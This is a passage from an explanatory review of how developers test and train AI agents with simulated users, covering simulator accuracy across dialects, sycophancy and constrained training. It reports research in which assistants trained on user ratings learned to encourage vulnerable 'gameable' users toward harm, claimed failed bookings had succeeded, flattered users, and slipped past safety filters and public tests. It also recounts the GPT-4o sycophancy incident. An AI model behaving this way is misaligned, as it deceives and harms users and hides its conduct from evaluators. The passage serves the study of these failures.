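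Telling the simulator to be more difficult doesn't reliably help. Zhou and colleagues tested a prompt on 50 tasks that asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people on those tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose above the human rate, signs of emotion became rarer instead of more common, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

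The participants were also playing a role and, unlike ordinary customers, lost nothing if a booking went wrong. The team used a language model to screen out conversations with poor role-playing. In a check on 51 conversations, the screen rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it removed careless or uncooperative participants, the gap between simulators and actual customers may be larger than measured.

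The benchmark's automatic score also often disagreed with people's judgments. People considered the task successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of those it marked as successes. Known faults in the benchmark's tasks may explain some of this disagreement. Even so, a developer who computes a cost automatically should check it against what people report, because a simulator could predict that cost perfectly and still miss harm that the cost doesn't measure.

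### Which users a simulator represents

A simulator can be right about the average over all users while being badly wrong about some of them. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Lost in Simulation* with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They used only the retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the only agent.

In the first experiment, only the simulator changed. On all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0 percent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, so the choice of simulator shifted the measured success rate by nearly nine points. The rate may have been higher with the newer simulator because that model is more capable, or because it saw the tasks during training.

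To select a smaller set of tasks for the comparison with people, the team ran every task five times with GPT-4o as the customer and chose 18, three at each possible success rate from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 20. Each participant completed four of these tasks. The agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time with participants in the United States.

On the same 18 tasks, the rate with simulated users is 50.0 percent, which follows from how the team chose the tasks. This is about 5 points higher than the 45.2 percent with real users. Using the 67.0 to 75.9 percent on all 115 tasks instead would overstate the difference at 22 points or more, because the smaller set contains a larger share of hard tasks.

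Even that small difference is the result of larger errors in opposite directions that partly cancel. The agent never completed the hardest tasks in the five simulated runs, but it completed 30.8 percent of them with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 percent, its success rate with people was only 39.0 percent. The calibration error, in which such errors don't cancel, was 15.1 points.

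The way the team chose the tasks probably explains part of the error at the hard end. An agent that completes a task 20 percent of the time still has about a one in three chance of failing all five runs. The agent was probably unlucky on some of the tasks with a simulated rate of zero, and would have done better on them in a second set of simulated runs too. Bad luck is less likely to explain the shortfall at the 60 percent level, and it can't explain differences between groups of people, since the team compared every group with the same simulated results.

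Those differences were large. The team recruited white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English in three age groups, and people aged 18 to 34 in the other countries.

| Participants | Age | Agent's success (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| | 35–54 | 52.2 | 11.3 |
| | 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 |
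| US, African American Vernacular English | 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| | 35–54 | 39.9 | 21.6 |
| | 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated rate. With speakers of African American Vernacular English it succeeded 39.4 percent of the time, so the simulator overestimated its success by more than 10 points. For speakers of that dialect aged 55 and over, the overestimate was nearly 17 points. A developer relying on this simulator would have missed the difference between dialects, which remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Race and dialect coincided in this sample, so the study doesn't establish whether race, dialect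 or something else caused the difference.

Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. The calibration errors of single groups need some caution because most groups had about 40 people, which gives around 27 conversations at each level of difficulty. The calibration error adds up absolute differences, so random variation can only increase it, and even a perfect simulator would show an error of roughly 5 points with this many conversations. The gap between the two dialects, 11.7 against 20.3 points over all ages, is too large to be an artefact of random variation, since both dialect groups were more than twice as large as most groups.

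The team also tried to correct the simulator with prompts, but the same change could improve it for one group and worsen it for another. Asking it to be less polite reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user a typical first name and a city reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants but increased it by 8.6 points for Kenyan participants.

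Developers relying on the simulated conversations would also have looked for the wrong faults. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was responsible. They blamed the agent alone in 48.9 percent of the simulated failures but in only 24.5 percent of the human ones. In 62.2 percent of the human failures they blamed the user, who might have misread the instructions or left something out. An agent for the public has to cope with such mistakes, and simulated customers who make fewer of them give it less practice.

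### What an assistant learns from its simulator

Neither of these studies trained an agent on the simulators it compared. Training could widen the gap, since an agent can learn to exploit its simulator's errors. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluated each simulator by the assistant trained on it.

One study trained copies of one small language model by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. The first simulator was a general-purpose model instructed to play a user. Two others made the role-playing more realistic by starting from a real user's first message, and one of these also added a personality trait, such as impatience. The fourth was the same general-purpose model, fine-tuned on the user's side of about 269,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of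 exchanges with ChatGPT models. After each simulated conversation, two other language models scored the assistant, and those scores were its reward.

The team then asked 283 people to work with two assistants side by side on a piece of writing, such as a blog post, for at least five turns. The participants chose the better reply at every turn. The assistant trained with the plain role-playing simulator won 50.6 percent of comparisons against the starting assistant, so people had no detectable preference. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 54.3 to 61.8. It also won 57.3 percent of comparisons against the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator.

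The advantage is modest but real. It doesn't show that fine-tuning beats every kind of role-playing, because the only role-playing simulator whose assistant people tried was the simplest one. On a benchmark built from real conversations and scored by language models, the two more realistic role-playing simulators produced better assistants than the simplest one, but worse than the fine-tuned simulator. A larger fine-tuned simulator improved the assistant further on this benchmark, but a larger role-playing one made no significant difference.

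Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant on simulators it had not trained with. The judges' scores in the table are on a scale from 0 to 100. The last row uses a simulator that no assistant trained with, fine-tuned on a separate set of WildChat conversations.

| Simulated user in the test | Starting assistant | Trained with plain role-playing | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
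| Plain role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing with personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The role-play-trained assistant scores about as well as its rival when tested with the simulator it trained with. It scores 5 points lower when the role-playing users have personalities, and about 10 points lower with the fine-tuned simulators. A developer who tested it only with the training simulator would have missed this. Suh and colleagues suggest that testing across simulators can be a practical substitute for testing with people.

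The results support only part of that suggestion. Testing across simulators identified the assistant that people preferred. But the role-play-trained assistant scored about 12 points or more above the starting one with all four simulators, an improvement that real users didn't notice. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the simulated tests covered a wider range of tasks than the human study and the judges may have rewarded qualities that people don't value.

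### Why a low-scoring simulator can train a better assistant

The two sets of results seem to conflict. UserLM-8B, a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat conversations, scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index. Suh and colleagues used much the same recipe with a larger model and produced the simulator that trained the best assistant. Zhou and colleagues did not score that larger simulator, so no single simulator has been shown both to score low on the index and to train a good assistant, but the apparent conflict still needs an explanation.

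The task is part of the reason. A simulated customer in τ-bench has to follow detailed instructions, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with clicky switches and, if there is none, exchanging only the thermostat. UserLM learned from open-ended conversations with only a short summary of what the user wanted, and in τ-bench it sometimes forgot its role and introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Agents succeeded less often with each of the four simulators specially trained to imitate people than with real users, where their success rate was 63.6 percent. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' poor instruction-following, not to greater realism. Suh and colleagues likewise expect a WildChat simulator to struggle in τ-bench. A simulator that works for essay writing may be unsuitable for returns and refunds.

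The index and the win rate also measure different things. The index measures how closely a simulator's behaviour and ratings resemble people's, with one sixth of the score for predicting success. The win rate measures whether training with the simulator helps an assistant that people then use. An assistant may benefit from training on the kinds of confusing and incomplete messages that real people send, even if the simulator produces them too often or too rarely. UserLM's separate scores fit this explanation, since it did badly on style and information but scored 80.0 on reaction to errors, above GPT-4o's 72.4. Neither study tested the explanation.

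A simulator that helps train a safe agent may be unsuitable for testing it. If simulated users strain themselves five times as often as real ones, training on them might make an activity app more cautious, but testing on them would greatly overestimate how often the app leads to strain. A simulator with the right average rate of strain could give a good estimate for the current policy, yet include no users who would react badly to a new one. A developer may therefore need one simulator for training and another for estimating harm, and good results in one role are not evidence that a simulator is suitable for the other.

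Fine-tuning the simulator on real conversations doesn't guarantee that it stays realistic. Suh and colleagues note that the assistant changes during training and may steer conversations into situations that those real conversations don't cover. The simulator's replies there can become unrealistic, and the assistant may learn to exploit them. They propose starting simulated conversations from points within real ones and running them for only a few turns, or collecting new human data as the assistant changes. Short runs limit the accumulated error but also make it harder for the assistant to learn behavior that helps only later, such as asking a clarifying question early.

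### A precedent from tutoring software

Researchers on tutoring software had run into the same problem almost a decade earlier. They build student models, which are programs that predict how a student's knowledge changes after each exercise. They then use these models to work out the best order of exercises. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017) warned in *Robust Evaluation Matrix* that such simulations can overestimate how well a new teaching policy will work. When researchers test a policy on the same student model they used to produce it, the model's mistakes can make the policy look better than it is.

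Their remedy was to test each policy on several student models, including ones that were not used to design it. The results form a table with a row for each policy and a column for each model. A policy that does well under every model is a reasonable candidate for a classroom trial, but if it does best only under the model used to design it, its success probably depends on that model's assumptions.

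The method was illustrated with two cases, a fractions tutor and a concept-learning task. From the table, researchers could have seen in advance that one new policy might not help real students and that another might. These cases show that the method can be informative, but they provide little evidence of how often its warnings would be right.

Later trials have been much larger. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) describes an online tutoring system that learned which kind of help to give students in six science courses. After evaluating its policies on existing data, the team randomly assigned over 166,000 practice sessions to either a trained policy or randomly chosen help. The trained policies did better in every course, raising the rate of correct answers on a second attempt by 5.2 to 15.0 percent and the rate of successful sessions by 1.1 to 4.3 percent.

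The trial is strong evidence that a policy chosen from existing data can help real students. It is weaker evidence about the accuracy of the earlier estimates, because those covered individual requests for help, while the trial measured whole sessions. The trial also compared the policy with random help, not with the best policy a teacher might write.

The 2017 question arises again with language models. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains a tutor on a single simulated student, then tests it on separate benchmarks with other students and judges to see whether it has learned to teach or has only adapted to the student and judge it trained with.

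### A checking procedure

A developer can combine these methods into one procedure:

1. Choose one agent, stop it from learning, and run it in the same situations with real and simulated users. The baseline policy is the natural choice because people already use it.
2. Reserve the people in this comparison for testing, and use different people's data to build or improve the simulator. Split the testers into groups and compare them with each other, to see how much disagreement is normal between people.
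3. Report the cost, the reward and the users' behaviour separately, for each subgroup and for easy and difficult situations.
4. Repeat the comparison with several simulators built in different ways. Test every candidate policy on simulators it did not train with.
5. Repeat the whole check when the agent or the population of users changes substantially.

The invented activity app shows how the fourth step can help. Two prompts a day exceed the strain limit of 0.5 in simulator B but not in simulator A. One prompt a day leads to an expected 0.17 strains per person over 84 days in both, so it is easier to defend whichever simulator is right. A developer with only simulator A would have had no reason to doubt that two prompts a day stay within the limit.

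Agreement between simulators is less reassuring when they share an assumption or leave out the same harm. Language-model simulators are especially likely to share faults, because developers train them on similar text in similar ways. Most of the general-purpose models that Zhou and colleagues tested erred in the same direction, by making the agent's job too easy.

The first step is also limited because a match between simulated and real users under the baseline agent gives no information about actions the baseline never takes. Comparing them under the candidate would be much more informative, but it would expose people to the policy whose safety is in question. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely on simulators and having people complete a smaller set of easy and difficult tasks in each domain. This is sensible when participants are only pretending to be customers and risk nothing,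 but for a health app even the smaller set may need the permission and precautions of a clinical study.

Step 3 includes the cost because none of the three 2026 studies measured harm. They measured whether an agent completed a task, how users behaved and rated the agent, and which of two assistants people preferred. A simulator could match real users on all of these measures and still give the wrong rate of harm. Researchers also have no established way to convert a User-Sim Index or a calibration error for task success into a bound on cost.

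Measuring harm directly would require far more people than these studies had. Under the app's per-person guarantee, at most 5 percent of users may receive a driving prompt. If the true share among delivery drivers were 10 percent, twice the limit, a sample of 40 drivers would still have a 22 percent chance of including two or fewer affected drivers, which would look like compliance. Most groups in the study by Seshadri and colleagues were about that size.

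When a harm is rare, a developer can compare how often simulated and real users experience more common events that tend to precede it. In the activity app, these might be reports of tiredness after a second prompt, or prompts opened within seconds of a car journey ending. If real users report tiredness twice as often as simulated ones, the simulator's figure for strains is probably too low. Matching rates would be weaker evidence that the figure is right, because the simulator could still be wrong about how often tiredness leads to a strain.

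## Checking whether the reward pays the agent to manipulate users

An agent trained in a simulator that predicts people's reactions perfectly can still be harmful if the reward is based on the wrong reactions. Many agents get reward when users respond in certain ways, such as clicking an item or giving a reply a thumbs-up. An agent can increase this reward by serving users better, but also by flattering them or steering them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Training reinforces any behaviour that increased the reward, so an agent can learn to manipulate users without planning to.

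*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a mild example from real feedback, in which a chat assistant was trained to earn "love" reactions. Users generally give these as a conversation ends. The trained assistant said "bye" more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The most heavily trained version sometimes ended conversations for no reason.

### Training an assistant on simulated ratings

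In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on user ratings could lead to serious harm. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose developer had already trained it to avoid harmful replies, and used it as an assistant in four settings.

| Setting | Simulated user | What the assistant learned to do |
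|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes being supported | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
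| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another language model wrote the 128,000 opening situations. The assistant then held conversations of one or two turns, and a language model standing in for the user rated them. The researchers selected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and updated the assistant to make replies like those in the well-rated conversations more likely and those in the badly rated ones less likely. They repeated this with the updated assistant until the ratings stopped rising. Their update method needs only individual examples marked good or bad, which is how thumbs-up and thumbs-down data comes.

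Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model's replies had been mostly unproblematic. The researchers found the same pattern in another family of models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

### Harm to 2 percent of users

At first, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded harm. This is especially unrealistic for therapy conversations, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth more than encouragement. The researchers therefore divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users, whose backgrounds suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement, while the others rewarded good advice.

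Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while advising everyone else appropriately. It also did this when the backgrounds didn't describe the gameable users as gullible, so it could identify them from other cues.

An invented example shows why training leads an agent to target gameable users. Suppose 2 percent of users are gameable, and 90 percent of them give a thumbs-up to harmful encouragement, compared with 10 percent of other users. Sensible advice gets a thumbs-up from 60 percent of each group. The average thumbs-up rate is then 60.0 percent if the agent gives everyone sensible advice and 11.6 percent if it gives everyone harmful encouragement. If it encourages only the gameable users and gives the rest sensible advice, the average is 60.6 percent. This is the highest of the three, but a developer watching the average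 would see a rise of only 0.6 points.

An average cost can hide the harm too. Suppose everyone has the same number of conversations, and the agent harms 2 percent of users in half of theirs and nobody else:

$$0.02\times 0.5+0.98\times 0=0.01$$

Harm occurs in 1 percent of conversations, so the agent passes a limit of 2 percent. It may also pass a limit on how many people ever experience harm. After ten conversations, nearly all the gameable users have been harmed at least once, but they make up only 2 percent of users, and the activity app's per-person guarantee allows 5 percent.

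If the operator applied the same 2 percent limit to gameable users alone, the agent would fail, because their rate is 50 percent. The operator rarely knows exactly who these users are, but a rough grouping can be enough. If the operator flags 10 percent of users as possibly vulnerable, and they include all the gameable ones, the rate in the flagged group is 10 percent, five times the limit. Grouping by age or country wouldn't help if gameable users were spread evenly across the groups, because every group would have a rate of 1 percent.

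### Safeguards and tests that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75 percent of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But they did improve the assistant's scores on public safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

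Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried four versions of this filter, which often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy talk and politics settings, the filter removed much of the clearly harmful material, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

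After the harmful training, scores often didn't change on public tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is wrong. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the differences from the original model disappeared. The assistant's written reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so it wasn't a reliable warning either.

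The simulated feedback is the weakest part of this evidence, because Williams and colleagues designed it to reward harm. Real people might not give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encouraged them to take drugs. The researchers accept that their feedback isn't representative in every setting, and they call the advice setting unrealistic because its users have a good experience after making the harmful choice. But they argue that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority of real users reward harm. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people rating them.

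This reply makes it plausible that such users exist, but it doesn't show that a commercial assistant would learn to target them. Every user in therapy talk began with a harmful desire, so 2 percent of them would be a much smaller share of a general assistant's users. The ratings were also the main or only reward in these experiments, whereas companies usually combine several rewards.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

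User ratings seem to have contributed to a related failure in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI knew something was wrong, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time.

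The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and the company released the update because users had responded well. A trial that measures approval is a poor check on a model trained partly to win approval, because flattery raises both the trial's approval scores and the training reward.

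OpenAI's published model guidelines already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI has since said it will block releases over sycophancy even when user trials look good.

### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. In the standard method, a developer first trains a reward model to predict which replies people prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. The ideal result is

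$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here x is the user's message, y is a reply, π₀ is the starting policy and r is the reward. The number β sets how strongly training optimizes for the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the user's message contains a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it with probability p. Let m₁ be the average of e^{βr} over agreeing replies and m₀ the average over correcting ones. After training, the probability of agreement is

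$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

This is higher than p exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. For example, if p is 20 percent and every agreeing reply gets a reward of 1 and every correction gets 0, agreement rises to 40 percent at β = 1 and 65 percent at β = 2. The bias in the reward is the same in both cases, but stronger training amplifies it more.

When training is weak, a developer can predict whether sycophancy will rise or fall by comparing the average reward for replies that agree with the user to the average for replies that correct the user. Strong training can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average, because a few agreeing replies may have very high rewards.

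To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, the team used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The team then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

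Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of each agreeing reply whenever this number is positive. In the example, the penalty is 1 and agreement stays at 20 percent. The correction doesn't remove sycophancy present before training. It also needs a program that reliably detects agreement, and the assistant may learn to exploit that program's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested the correction in training.

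The bias may not come from a general human preference for flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human choices between replies. People chose the more validating reply more often than the less validating one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user deserved agreement.

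But a preference that is weak on average can still be strong in one dataset. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users compare replies to their own messages, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to represent diverse values.

Correcting the reward wouldn't remove every cause of inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also placed a short description of the user directly before the message, as an assistant with a memory might do. Without further training, this raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

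### Misleading someone with true statements

Sycophancy can also cause harm that is visible only over a whole conversation. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) model how someone might become dangerously confident in a false belief through long conversations with a chatbot.

In the model, a user starts out 50 percent sure of a claim. In each round, the user states an opinion, the chatbot reports one of two pieces of evidence, and the user updates their belief by the rules of probability. An impartial chatbot picks one of the two pieces at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports, or invents, whatever best supports the opinion the user stated in that round.

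The team simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of something false. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but happened in half the conversations with an always sycophantic one. Allowing only true evidence reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to report. Warning users about sycophancy also helped. Even with both measures, the rate was higher than with an impartial chatbot once at least a fifth of the replies were sycophantic.

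The simulation shows that such spirals are possible, but it doesn't measure how common they are. The simulated users reason perfectly and get all their evidence from the chatbot, and Chandra and colleagues chose the numerical settings themselves. The result still matters to developers, because an assistant penalized only for false statements receives no penalty for misleading people with selected truths.

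### Estimating how a recommender would change preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict gradual changes in users before releasing a recommender system. It represents a person's preferences as a list of numbers, u, and each item as another list, x. The dot product u·x measures how much the person engages with the item.

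Preferences can't be observed directly, so the team trains a neural network to estimate each person's current preferences from records of what people were shown and what they chose. A formula that the designer has assumed turns these estimates into the probability of choosing each item. To test a new recommender, the team runs it on simulated people and updates their estimated preferences after each choice.

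The designer then has to decide which changes are acceptable. Because users may judge a change by their new preferences, Carroll and colleagues compare it with "safe shifts", which are changes that the designer is willing to trust. One option is no change at all. Another is the change that would occur if the recommender showed random items, as a rough approximation of having no recommender. The distance from a safe shift is

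$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t\cdot u_t-x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

where xₜ is the item the person chooses with the new recommender, uₜ is their preferences at that point, and uₜ^safe is the preferences they would have had under the safe shift. A large distance means that people now enjoy items that would otherwise have interested them much less.

The team tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They compared a recommender trained only for long-term engagement with one that was also penalized for moving away from the safe shifts. The distances below are calculated from the team's reported averages, with the change under random items as the baseline.

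| Recommender | Engagement | True distance | Distance estimated by the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for engagement only | 7.49 | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| Also penalised for shifts | 5.28 | 0.71 | 1.54 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the unwanted change but reduced engagement by about 30 percent. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but its estimate of the first one's distance was less than half the true value. An operator who set a limit of 4 would have approved that recommender, although its true distance was more than double the limit. The method is therefore better suited to comparing recommenders than to proving that one stays within a limit.

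With real users, nobody would know the true distance, because Carroll and colleagues can check predicted choices against real ones but can't do the same for predicted preferences. They also designed their simulation so that changing users' preferences would increase the reward, which isn't true of every real recommender. Their definition of safe shifts is deliberately cautious, so the method may flag a recommender that helps someone discover a worthwhile new interest.

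### Checks a reviewer can run

A reviewer can test a reward before any training by checking whether it scores manipulative replies higher than honest ones. For each harm the developer wants to avoid, the reviewer writes both kinds of reply, such as an admission that a booking failed and a false confirmation. If the false confirmation scores higher, training will probably make false confirmations more common. Shapira and colleagues' results suggest using many replies of each kind and comparing the highest scores as well as the averages. The reviewer should also separate the results by type of claim and user. When the reward comes directly from users, the scores are a simulator's predictions of how people would react, so they include the simulator's errors.

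After training, the reviewer can send the same request from users with different backgrounds and see whether the replies change in harmful ways. The test should use situations like those in training, because the public tests missed the behaviour that Williams and colleagues found. It should also include many possibly vulnerable users. In the earlier example, where harm occurs in 1 percent of conversations, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 37 percent chance of containing no harm. For a sample of ten conversations with gameable users, that chance is 0.1 percent.

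A trial should measure something the reward leaves out, such as whether the ticket exists or whether an expert finds the whole conversation sound. Asking users again later can reveal regret. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But rewarding long-term results can also encourage an agent to change what satisfies people. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement without a penalty moved preferences more than twice as far from the safe shift as one trained for immediate engagement. Williams and colleagues saw no significant increase in harm when they trained over as many as ten steps, but that training was unstable.

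The reviewer should repeat these checks on the final combination of rewards, since the changes in OpenAI's update had looked beneficial when tested separately. The reviewer and developer should also agree in advance which findings would block a release. Some of OpenAI's testers had noticed something was off, but the company gave more weight to favourable user ratings.

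## Training under a safety constraint, and what carries over to real users

Once a developer has chosen a reward, a cost and a cost limit, constrained training algorithms can search for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping the expected cost within the limit. These algorithms control only the cost they can measure, which is the cost to simulated users.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

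Since a fixed penalty for harm gives no assurance, the most common constrained algorithms change the penalty's weight during training. The weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the agent learns to maximise

$$\tilde J(\pi)-\lambda\big(\tilde J_C(\pi)-\ell\big)$$

Here J̃ is the policy's expected reward, J̃_C is its expected cost, and ℓ is the cost limit. The tilde marks quantities measured in the simulator. Training repeats three steps:

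1. Run the current policy on simulated users and estimate its average reward and cost.
2. Change the policy to increase the reward minus λ times the cost.
3. Raise λ if the cost is above the limit and lower it if the cost is below, but never let it fall under zero.

In the driving example, sending a prompt half the time when the sensor reports no driving leads to an expected 0.42 driving prompts per person, so sending one with probability q leads to 0.84q. Suppose the total reward is 2q − q², so extra prompts help less and less. In the table, λ starts at zero, and each update adds the cost minus the limit of 0.5. Between updates, the agent finds the best q for the current λ.

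| Updates to λ | λ | Chance of a prompt, q | Simulated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Every policy before the last exceeds the limit, but this does no harm because no real user receives the prompts. Practical algorithms estimate the cost from samples and improve the policy only slightly between updates, so the cost often rises above and falls below the limit before it settles.

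Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to keep the intermediate policies near the limit too. At each update, it uses data from the current policy to estimate how a small change would affect reward and cost. It then chooses the change with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. The estimates are reliable only for small changes, so the algorithm also caps how much the policy can change at each update.

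The theorem behind this method bounds the worst violation at each update but doesn't rule violations out. If the bound allowed an excess of 0.1 over a limit of 0.5, every policy in the sequence could reach 0.6. Tangri and Calliess make the same point and found that the method often exceeded the limit when it learned directly in their test environments.

Developers of chat assistants also use constrained training. They look for the most helpful policy whose replies stay within limits on harmfulness, and models trained on human judgements score both qualities. An error in the harmfulness model has the same effect as an error in a simulated user, because training controls only the harmfulness score.

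### Meeting the limit in the simulator

When training succeeds, it establishes that J̃_C(π) ≤ ℓ. Safety requires J_C(π) ≤ ℓ, where J_C is the expected cost with real users.

Constrained training makes differences between training and real use more dangerous, because it tends to produce a policy that causes as much harm as the constraint allows. If causing more harm earns more reward, the best permitted policy is exactly at the limit, as in the table, so any underestimate of the harm leads to a violation. If real phones miss one driving moment in ten, instead of the one in twenty assumed in training, the trained policy causes 1.0 driving prompts per person, twice the limit.

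*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) measured this kind of slippage between two simulators. A drone policy trained in one simulator flew 100 routes in a more detailed one without further training. The average deepest incursion into an obstacle rose from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres, and the worst was 97.1 millimetres. The paper suggests making the obstacles correspondingly larger during training. A physical drone flew ten of the routes with no incursions. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a drone that has an incursion on a quarter of its flights would still have about a 6 percent chance of completing ten without one.

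Developers can apply the same idea to a cost by training against a limit ℓ̃ in simulation that is lower than the real limit ℓ. To choose ℓ̃, they need to know how far the real cost can exceed the simulated cost.

### A bound on the simulator gap

In 2002, Kearns and Singh published an early version of the standard answer to what carries over from simulated to real users, and Tangri and Calliess give a current form. It applies to one fixed policy used with both simulated and real users, and it allows for two kinds of error.

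The initial-state error, ε₀, is the difference between the simulated and real mix of users when they first meet the agent. The per-step error, ε_T, is the average difference between simulated and real responses to the same action in the same state. Both use total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Suppose people can only follow a prompt or ignore it. If real people ignore it 31 percent of the time and simulated people 30 percent, the distance is 0.01.

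Let c_max be the highest cost of a single decision and γ the discount factor. From any state, the total cost can't exceed

$$M=c_{\max}(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

The derivation replaces real responses with simulated ones, one decision at a time:

1. Replace the real starting mix with the simulated one. This misplaces at most a share ε₀ of the probability, and each misplaced start can change the total by at most M. The expected cost therefore changes by at most ε₀M.
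2. Replace the response to the first decision. If the average error there is ε, the expected cost changes by at most γεM. The factor γ appears because the response affects only costs from the next decision onwards.
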